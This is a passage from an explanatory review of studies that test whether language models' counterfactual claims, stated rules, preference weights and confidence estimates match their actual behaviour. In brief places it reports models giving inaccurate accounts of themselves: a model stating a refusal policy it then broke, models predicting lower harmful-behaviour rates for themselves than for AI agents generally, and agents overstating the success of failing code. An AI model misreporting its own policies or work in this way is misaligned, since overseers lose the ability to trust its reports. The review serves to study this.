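The prompt had told the models to consider both questions, which partly indicated how the test would work. Even so, in 57.6% of adviser recommendations, the model left out at least one factor that scored higher for necessity than the weakest factor on its list. For sufficiency, the rate was 58.1%. The rates for risk ratings were 25.8% and 8.9%, but those prompts had at most four factors, so the models had few to leave out.

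A model choosing at random would almost never meet this standard, because if all 18 scores were different, only one of the 816 possible lists of three would contain the three highest. The models did far better than chance, but their omissions are still serious for someone relying on a single list. In the advisers task, the strongest omitted factor had an average necessity of 0.70, compared with 0.73, 0.58 and 0.48 for the first, second and third factors listed. The omitted factor's average is slightly inflated, because chance can raise the highest of 15 scores when each comes from only three runs.

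The order of the factors was only a rough guide to their influence. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency in the advisers task. In the risk task, it was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. When rating risk, the models named attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more.

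More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose factors. When reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of lists that omitted a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% to 40% for adviser lists and from 25% to 3% for risk lists. The order of the factors did not improve as steadily.

Necessity scores also depend on what replaces the original fact. For client profiles, Pawar and colleagues preferred to substitute the most different valid value, because the word "UNKNOWN" might influence the recommendation. On two Claude models, the first factor on the list scored 0.62 with a contrasting value and 0.53 with "UNKNOWN", and the three positions ranked in the same order either way. Whether the replacement contrasted with the original or resembled it mattered more. In the risk task, necessity was 0.71 when the first-named passage was replaced with one from a different risk category, and 0.31 when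 it was replaced with another of the same kind.

In the loan example, changing the income from $40,000 to $41,000 might have no effect, while changing it to $120,000 reverses the decision. "Income mattered most" is not definitely true or false until someone specifies the change, which the counterfactual format requires the model to do.

### Valid and minimal counterfactuals

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues note a common argument for the counterfactual format: people also tend to explain an outcome by contrasting it with another. The contrast can also expose a bad reason. Madsen and colleagues cite a recruitment system at Amazon that counted membership of a women's chess club against a candidate but membership of a chess club in the candidate's favour. Removing the word "women's" from the CV would reveal the bias.

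In their 2025 study of decision boundaries, Mayne and colleagues judge counterfactuals by two standards. A counterfactual is valid if the edited input produces the answer the model predicted when run in a fresh session. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have produced that answer. They give the example of a model that rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease, and would switch to low risk at 110. "I would have said low risk at 80" is valid but not minimal, and is far less informative than "at 110".

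To measure how far a valid counterfactual overshoots, they define its excess distance:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the model's edited version and x* is the closest version that gets the other answer. The distance d is Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results, so d ranges from 0 to 1.

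Suppose a loan application has four features, including an income of $40,000, and incomes range from $20,000 to $120,000. If the closest version that the assistant approves has an income of $52,000, its distance from the original is (12,000 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 4 = 0.03. If the assistant claims that it would approve at $80,000, that edit's distance is (40,000 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 4 = 0.10, so the excess distance is 0.07. If it claims that it would approve at $48,000 but rejects that version when tested, the counterfactual is invalid and has no excess distance.

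The difficulty is finding x*, since ordinary text has no end of possible edits. Mayne and colleagues used three small tables that contain every combination of a few features:

- **Income:** age and education, with 1,920 combinations. The model predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- **House prices:** floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, with 1,600 combinations. The model predicts whether the price is above $1.5 million.
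- **Heart disease:** age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, with 1,936 combinations. The model predicts whether the person has the disease.

Running a model on every row gives all its answers, which a program can search for the closest counterfactual. The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each had to explain its predictions by giving any edit that would change the answer and, in a separate continuation, the smallest such edit.

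| Result | Any edit | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Average validity on the income task | 97% | 36% |
| Exact smallest edit found, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Exact smallest edit found, best model on its best task | 19.7% | 31.5% |

When the models could choose any edit, they made larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 produced valid edits every time on all three tasks, so a test of validity alone would have given it a perfect score, but its edits overshot by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the full span of the tables. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time, which is the same kind of answer as the loan assistant's "I would approve at $10 million."

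When the models had to make the smallest edit, they usually changed too little. The validity of o3's counterfactuals fell to around 40%, although the valid ones exceeded the smallest edit needed by only 1% or 2%. This excess distance is calculated only for valid counterfactuals, so it doesn't measure how far the others missed, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge. The size of the miss won't matter to an applicant who raises their income to the promised level and is still refused, but an engineer might treat a near miss differently from a wild guess.

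### Why the edits fell short

Unstable answers, which could make a counterfactual fail in one run and succeed in the next, were not the main cause of invalid counterfactuals from Llama 3.3 70B on the income task. Mayne and colleagues reworded the question in 50 ways and allowed some randomness in the answers. The predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under all 50 wordings. The check covers only this model and task.

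Given a house and four alternatives, the reasoning models picked the closest alternative 98% to 100% of the time, so difficulty working out which edit is smallest can't explain their failures. The models without extended reasoning picked it 58% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. For Llama 3.3 70B on the house-price task, the trade-off between validity and minimality persisted across twenty rewordings of each request and three other measures of distance.

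In the 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B that the researchers read, the model calculated distances correctly but never reasoned about what its own answer would be after an edit. It often wrote as though the boundary belonged to another model that it could not inspect. Telling it to predict its own answer for each candidate edit raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of its predictions were wrong. Mayne and colleagues suggest that this is unsurprising, because standard training rewards models for learning about the world but does little to reward learning about their own decisions. Later work has tried to add that incentive to training.

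### Why larger models do better in some studies

The seven models' general ability had no clear relationship with their results. Kalyvas and colleagues, however, found that results improved with size in ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models edited film reviews and, in a second task, passages that might or might not imply a statement. On film reviews, the share of edits that changed the model's own classification rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. After allowing for task, model family and prompt, the share was about 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in size.

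The range of model sizes is part of the explanation. The smallest model of known size in the study by Mayne and colleagues has 27 billion parameters, and much of the improvement had already occurred by that size. Qwen 72B did no better than Qwen 32B on either of Kalyvas and colleagues' tasks.

The two studies also measure the size of an edit differently. Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal changes too, but judged them by how much of the text stayed the same. Changing "dull" to "engaging" alters one word, yet it can move a review from one end of the scale to the other. The equivalent in the house-price table would be a jump to the largest house, which would show up as excess distance. The success rate of nearly 90% on film reviews should therefore be compared with the 97% validity that Mayne and colleagues found with a free choice of edit, and it doesn't contradict the 36%.

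General knowledge also helps more with reviews than with income predictions. Any competent reader knows which words make a review positive, and most would agree on the result of changing them. But general knowledge isn't enough to tell at which level of education a particular model changes its guess about a 40-year-old's income. The income test therefore comes much closer to measuring what the model knows about itself, and larger models had no evident advantage in it.

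Kalyvas and colleagues tested three prompts, one of which combined an importance list with a counterfactual claim. It made the model name the key evidence first, then allowed changes only to the words the model had named. Compared with the other two prompts, it produced edits closer to the original text in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, and edits that better matched human-marked evidence in 15 of 20.

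Naming the evidence first reliably improved how the edits looked, but its effect on faithfulness was less consistent. In 13 of the 20 combinations, edits made with this prompt changed the models' classifications less often than edits made in a single continuous conversation. Compared with the plain prompt, they changed classifications less often in 9 combinations and more often in 11. The three largest Qwen models did worse with it on both tasks, by between 0.6 and 11 points, while Llama 70B did 7 points better on film reviews. Where the edits became less faithful, the models' lists may have left out words that their classifications depended on.

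### Generating several counterfactuals and checking them

A program can check a counterfactual with one run of the model, so a developer can ask the model for several attempts instead of relying on the first. Randl and colleagues had models write several candidates with high randomness and kept those that passed the check. They also give a formula for estimating how many attempts this takes. On average, the method was 16 times faster than SHAP, an older technique that calculates each word's contribution by removing words in many combinations.

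If each attempt had an independent 36% chance of being valid, seven attempts would produce at least one valid counterfactual about 96% of the time. Real attempts may all repeat the same mistake, which would make extra attempts less useful. When the edit changes a single number, a program can search for the counterfactual without the model's suggestions. For example, if a higher income never hurts an application, the program can halve the range between $40,000 and $120,000 at each step and find the income at which the assistant starts to approve, to the nearest $1,000, in seven runs.

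An applicant who receives a checked counterfactual has a true statement about the assistant, no matter how many earlier attempts failed. But the success rate after checking is weak evidence of how well the assistant knows itself, so a developer who publishes that rate should also publish the number of attempts per explanation.

Even a checked counterfactual can mislead people about similar cases. In a bank example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a random forest, which combines many decision trees, gives an applicant the better decision if they work more hours, but not if the hours increase further. Most people would take "I would approve at $52,000" to mean that $55,000 would be approved too.

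### Counterfactual claims from models of 2026

Recent models still make basic mistakes about the effects of edits. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) built a benchmark that includes tasks from both formats, described in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. In one task, a model writes an edit that would change its answer. In another, it chooses the part of a prompt whose removal would affect its output most. They compare each score with that of a simple rule based only on the model's overall tendencies. If edits change a model's answers 5% of the time, for example, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time without any self-knowledge. Across 18 models, they found some skill beyond this baseline, but the rankings differed from task to task and did not simply follow general ability.

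In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When given both versions of the problem, each model had predicted that its answer would stay the same.

Javadov and colleagues found the same tendency on a larger scale. They gave models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only part of the available input and asked what they would answer with all of it. When the task was to name a film's genres from either its plot summary or its poster, the models predicted that their answer would change in a median of 9.6% of cases. Supplying the missing part changed the answer in 70.1%. Across four tasks, answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two no answers changed.

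Some of this gap comes from the set-up. Adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change, but the median was still 62.9% under a looser standard. The prompt also told the models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing part would add nothing. When the researchers removed that sentence for two models, the predicted rate on the genre task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, which was still too low. The main experiments ran without extended reasoning, but two small models showed the same gap when they used it.

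The models were much more reliable when they reported that something was missing. On the genre task, when a model reported that the summary or poster was not enough to settle the answer, supplying the missing part changed its answer in a median of 77.6% of cases. But such reports were rare and covered only 13.9% of the cases in which the answer changed. A developer could reasonably act on a model's warning that more information might change its answer, but the absence of a warning is not good evidence that the answer would stay the same.

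These errors run in the opposite direction from those in the tables. The models in the 2025 study overestimated the effect of small edits when they had to name the smallest one that would change their prediction. When Javadov and colleagues' models had to predict the effect of new information, they underestimated it. No single correction, such as discounting every claim that an answer would change, would fix both errors.

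## Rules and weights: comparing the stated policy with the choices made

Rules are unusually easy to test because a rule implies an answer for every application it covers, while a counterfactual claim is about only one edited application. A program can keep generating applications and comparing the assistant's decisions with the rule.

### Testing both sides of the 40% line

To generate cases for the rule "I reject when debt exceeds 40% of income", a program draws an income and a debt-to-income ratio and multiplies them to get the debt. It fills in the other facts at random, because the rule is supposed to hold whatever they are.

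Read literally, the rule covers only applicants above the line, so an assistant that rejected everyone would never violate it. A tester should therefore ask for a complete rule, such as "I reject when debt exceeds 40% of income and approve otherwise", and draw half of the cases from below the line. The table shows how four imaginary assistants would do if each stated this rule. The applicants' debt-to-income ratios are spread evenly from 30% to 50%, and half of the applicants have missed a payment.

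| What the assistant really does | Wrong approvals in 100 cases above 40% | Wrong rejections in 100 cases below 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects above 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 100 |
| Rejects above 45% | About 50 | 0 |
| Rejects above 40% or after a missed payment | 0 | About 50 |

Cases near the line are the most informative. If the ratios ran from 0 to 100%, the assistant with the 45% threshold would wrongly approve only about 8 of every 100 cases above the line.

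After 100 cases without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 clean cases. Both figures apply only to applications like the ones the program draws. If the assistant treats applications from one postcode differently and the program never varies the postcode, the test will miss the difference.

### Vague terms, exceptions and rules written as code

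Suppose the assistant instead writes, "I reject when debt is high relative to income, unless there are mitigating circumstances." A program can't test this, because neither "high" nor "mitigating circumstances" has a fixed meaning. An exception is harmless if it is precise. The assistant could write its rule as code:

`reject = debt / income > 0.40 and not (years_in_job >= 5 and missed_payments == 0)`

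A program can run this line on any application and compare the result with the assistant's decision. The code also specifies details that a sentence might leave unclear, such as what happens at exactly 40%.

A precise self-report can still be false. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate flips of named coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. For 40 of the coins, the model saw only flips, not the probability. When it then had to state each probability, its answers matched its own flips less well than guessing the same number for every coin would have.

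Code also works best when the facts are already in separate fields. Rules about free text are harder, as Mittal (2026) found in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, a study of safety policies that four models had acquired in ordinary training. Mittal asked each model to state its policy on 45 kinds of request, with "concrete, testable criteria". A judge model then sorted the policies into absolute refusals, refusals with exceptions, policies that also depended on phrasing, and policies too vague to test.

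OpenAI's o4-mini followed its stated policies most consistently, averaging 80%, compared with 25% for Llama 3.3 70B. But o4-mini had no testable policy for 13 of the 45 categories. Asked about hate speech, for example, it replied only that it couldn't share that. The 80% excludes these categories, and penalising them lowers the score to 57%. Without the penalty, a model can raise its score by declining to state the rules it would break.

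The study reveals less about exceptions, because the program dropped a prompt when it could not tell whether a stated exception applied. All 14,072 violations came from a set of prompts that Mittal treats as plainly harmful, and the program predicted a refusal for these under every type of policy. The scores therefore mostly reflect how often each model refused.

Some stated policies were still clearly false. DeepSeek-V3.1 claimed that it refused all requests for religious proselytising, then complied with all ten, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. It may have claimed this because the question asked about "safety policy", which made the category sound dangerous. Mittal acknowledges that the questions may have led models to state stricter policies than they otherwise would have.

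### Asking a model to state a planted rule

Nobody knows the true rule behind a refusal, so researchers often train a model to follow a rule they chose, check that it does, and ask it to state the rule.

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) compares the rules models state with the labels they choose, using a dataset called ArticulateRules. The dataset contains 29 types of simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The model sees strings of five words labelled true or false and has to label a new one. Some of the new strings are altered, for example with a misspelling or the Spanish "gato" in place of "cat", to test whether the model has learned exactly the right rule. In separate tasks, the model sees labelled strings and either picks the rule from two options or writes it in its own words.

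Most of this work dates from the first half of 2023. The table gives each model's average accuracy on the three types of rule it classified best.

| Model | Labels ordinary strings | Labels altered strings | Picks the rule | Writes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (13 billion parameters) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
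| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Sherburn and colleagues found that GPT-3 could apply a rule almost perfectly and still do no better than chance at recognising it. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on a narrow set of examples, until it could classify well using ten types of rule, but it wrote the correct rule in none of 200 attempts. Finally, they trained it on correct explanations of nine types and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each type. Its written answers were still wrong every time for seven of the ten.

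GPT-4 could have reached 72% without observing its own reasoning, because the labelled strings were in the prompt and it could have worked out the rule from them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) prevented this by putting the examples only in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 mathematical functions with meaningless names, then asked it to define each function in Python. It defined some of them correctly and failed on others.

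*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) reports the closest later test to ArticulateRules. GPT-4 saw objects such as "medium blue rectangle", some of which fitted an invented adjective, and had to state the rule for when the adjective applied and label new objects. Loo and colleagues used a model to convert the stated rules to Python, then corrected the code by hand. For rules that combined size, colour and shape, GPT-4's labels agreed with its own stated rule 96.3% of the time, but only 44.1% of its final rules were equivalent to the correct one.

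These two figures measure different things. A model that has learned the wrong rule can still describe it accurately, and comparing that description with the planted rule would count a true report as false. However, GPT-4 wrote each rule and then labelled the objects in the same reply, so the 96.3% may only show that it could follow a rule it had just written. Having it label the objects in a fresh session would have been a stricter test.

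Newer models also produce rules that work but are not the intended ones. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that o3, Claude and Gemini models gave for abstract grid puzzles. In three sets of results, 56% to 60% of the rules were the intended ones, and another 19% to 36% were correct but unintended.

### Planting numeric preferences

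Many decisions depend on several facts at once, and a list of weights can describe such a policy as precisely as code can. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can report weights they learned only from examples.

They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos, which differed in five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. For each chooser, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The chooser always took the option with the higher total:

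total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each w is a weight and each x is an attribute's value, adjusted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for natural light and −30 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in these two attributes. If condo A is 0.5 higher on light and 0.2 higher on ceiling height, its total is 60 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.2 = 24 points higher, so he takes A.

The experiment then had four steps:

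1. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each chooser. The weights never appeared in the training data.
2. Each model made 50 new choices for each chooser, every one in a separate session.
3. A logistic regression estimated the weights behind those choices. This method treats the probability of choosing A as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s is A's total minus B's, and finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely.
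4. In other sessions, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute, without making a choice. The researchers averaged ten reports for each chooser.

The main comparison is between the reported weights and those estimated from the choices. The planted weights serve only to check that the training worked. The table gives the correlations.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
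| Planted weights and weights estimated from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Estimated weights and the model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Estimated weights and reports from the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Estimated weights and the model's reports, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models, which serve as the control, did not report the weights accurately, so common sense about condos is not enough to guess them. The fine-tuned models also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they were not shown those choices when reporting.

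The reports were still rough. Their correlation of 0.54 with the estimated weights means they account for about 30% of the variation in those weights. Some of the unexplained variation may come from error in the estimates, since 50 choices don't determine five weights exactly.

To train the models on reports, Plunkett and colleagues showed them the correct weights of half the choosers, then tested them on the other half. The resulting correlations of about 0.75 are close to 0.80, the highest they cite for people describing their own choices.

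The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new choosers, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, the correlation between estimated and reported weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These results are harder to interpret because common sense about what each chooser would like could shape both the choices and the reports.

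### Looking inside accurate and inaccurate reporters

A model can learn to choose by the planted weights long before it can report them, so accurate choices don't show that it can describe the rule. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models and saved copies during training. Early in training, Qwen3-32B's choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report its weights. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions learned to choose well, but their reports tended to correlate negatively with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain.

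To test whether accurate reporters differ internally from inaccurate ones, the researchers built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For every model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. The accurate models apparently used more of the same parts of the new weights for both tasks.

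This could one day help with reports that no behavioural test can check, but it can't yet show whether a particular model's report is accurate, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Also, every accurate reporter started from the later copy of Qwen3-32B and every inaccurate one from the earlier copy, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect the amount of earlier training. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 choosers that all started from the earlier copy, similarity correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.20).

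### Broad self-descriptions

People more often ask models about general tendencies, such as whether they give in under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' descriptions of their tendencies with their behaviour on nine evaluations. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The model then predicted its own rate for each academic subject, and these predictions were compared with the measured rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% every time.

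Across all the evaluations, the correlation between the rates models predicted for themselves and their actual rates averaged 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. When they saw the same questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general", their answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, at 0.28. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were mostly describing AI assistants in general, which bears on whether a model has privileged access to facts about itself.

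On six evaluations of harmful behaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Their predictions were more accurate when they only had to choose which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour. The correlation was 0.22 when they weren't shown the test questions. This format doesn't require a model to state an incriminating number about itself. The larger and newer models showed no detectable advantage in describing themselves, although the data can't rule out a small one.

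The correlation of 0.04 is not directly comparable to the 0.54 that Plunkett and colleagues found, because the first is between rates across situations and the second is between weights across attributes. The tasks also differ in a way that probably matters, since Macbeth's weights apply in full to every condo choice, whereas a rate of giving in exists only across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of a model contains such a rate, which would make it hard for the model to report.

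### From planted rules to ordinary ones

Testers who plant a rule know the correct answer, and random weights prevent the model from guessing it from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues' results therefore show that some models can report numerical facts about how they choose, but not that a model can do the same for a policy it picked up in ordinary training. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices may have taught the models to report the weights as a side effect. Ordinary training may not have that effect.

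The rule used to check a model's self-report may not be exactly the rule the model follows. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model which seems to follow "contains the word 'lizard'" might really follow "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'". A test could reveal the difference only if it included the made-up word.

Planted rules are also short by design, while a model's ordinary policy may have no short description. The loan assistant will give five weights when asked, whether or not it decides by weighing five factors. A tester can check this by estimating weights from some of its decisions and using them to predict others. If even the best-fitting weights predict badly, no set of five weights would have been an accurate report.

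The bank can test the assistant's 40% rule without an answer key, since the rule itself implies what each decision should be. If the assistant breaks the rule in 30 of 100 cases, the bank knows the stated policy is wrong, though it may still have to work out the real one.

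## Confidence: scoring stated probabilities against outcomes

A stated confidence is easy to score wherever someone can check the answers, because the tester compares each number with one outcome and needs no edited inputs or repeated runs. However, a single outcome cannot refute a stated confidence between 0% and 100%, such as the loan assistant's 80% chance of default, so the tester can refute such reports only as a set.

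Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right. If each answer had an independent 90% chance of being right, we would expect 90 right answers, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. The result is 20 short, or 6.7 standard deviations, and a shortfall at least that large would happen by chance in about one in 40 million trials. If 85 were right, the shortfall would be only 1.7 standard deviations, and the tester would need more answers to judge whether the model is overconfident.

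In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found such a shortfall in a current model. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved spaces through differential equations, and to state its chance of settling each one. After they removed 13 unsuitable entries, the stated chances for the other 87 added up to about 54 expected successes, but the model settled nine. If the stated chances had been correct and the outcomes independent, the probability of nine or fewer successes would have been about 10⁻²⁴. Some of the problems had similar solutions, so the exact figure means little, but bad luck is unlikely to explain a shortfall of about 45.

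### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, a program groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its group.

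Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

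A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Anyone who already knows its average accuracy learns nothing from its confidence in a particular answer, yet a tester who measured only calibration would always pass the model.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is:

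p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If a model states probability q for an event whose true chance is p, its expected squared-error penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. For a true chance of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating 0.9. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating the true probability always gives the best expected score.

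Some sensible-looking penalties are improper. If the penalty were the distance between q and y, a model with a 0.7 chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if it stated 0.7, but only 0.30 if it stated 1.

The table compares three imaginary models that answer the same questions. Each gets 95% of the easy half right and 45% of the hard half, so all three are 70% accurate overall.

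| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 95% on easy questions, 45% on hard ones | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 99% on easy questions, 85% on hard ones | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.23 |

A user with enough past results could correct the overconfident model's numbers by reading 99% as 95% and 85% as 45%. This wouldn't help with the model that always states 70%, because it gives the same number for easy and hard questions.

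### Confidence in single answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to each lettered option, rather than asking it to state a number in words. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options, but less so when "none of the above" replaced one of them. The researchers also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. On unfamiliar kinds of task, these predictions were still informative but poorly calibrated.

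Recent tests mostly ask models to state their probabilities in their answers, since the internal probabilities of many commercial models aren't available. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some required exact arithmetic, and others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, both 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

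Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25%. This doesn't prove that all five were badly calibrated, because the imaginary calibrated model that always states 70% would also do worse, at 0.21. But a calibrated model should not average above 0.25, the maximum of its expected score p(1 − p). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, so its stated confidence was clearly wrong.

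Newer models can be overconfident too. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), models judged whether texts contained hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). The average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol exceeded their accuracy by 18 and 16 percentage points, respectively. Across the study's main group of models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15%. A developer who finds that a model is well calibrated on one kind of question therefore has to measure its calibration again on other kinds.

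Models that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a chart-reading quiz on which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% of the answers right, and Gemini got 84%.

Stated confidence can almost completely fail to discriminate between right and wrong answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined how models judge the age of a text's author. The correlation between stated confidence and being right was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Confidence on this task depended mostly on which model was answering, since each model stayed fairly close to its own average, which ranged from 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88% for Gemini.

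### Forecasts of success on long tasks

Agents that work through many steps have been badly overconfident about the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after inspecting the finished code.

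| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code didn't improve discrimination for any of the models. With 100 tasks, the small declines could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking solutions reassured the agents. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began because the programmer would need to know an obscure setting. The estimate made after seeing the code was 82%, but the code failed.

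Asking the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount on working and failing code, so the search lowered its confidence without making it better at spotting failures. Rescaling the estimates it gave without the search to fit the known results reduced the error to 0.01. For the other two models, confidence fell more on failing code, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

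Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every action on 499 programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

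Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated probabilities were related to their choices. They offered each model a series of coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, selected so that the model could do about half of them. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the estimates reflected something that guided behaviour. But the estimates were too high, which led the models to accept too many jobs. After seeing several results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the jobs, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

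Poorly calibrated forecasts can still help someone decide what to attempt. In the study of open conjectures, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.71. ChatGPT settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably start with the 17, but shouldn't expect to solve most of them. The study may somewhat overstate the model's overconfidence, because the model listed only conjectures it gave at least a 50% chance, and such a list is likely to contain many it overrated.

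### Training models to state better probabilities

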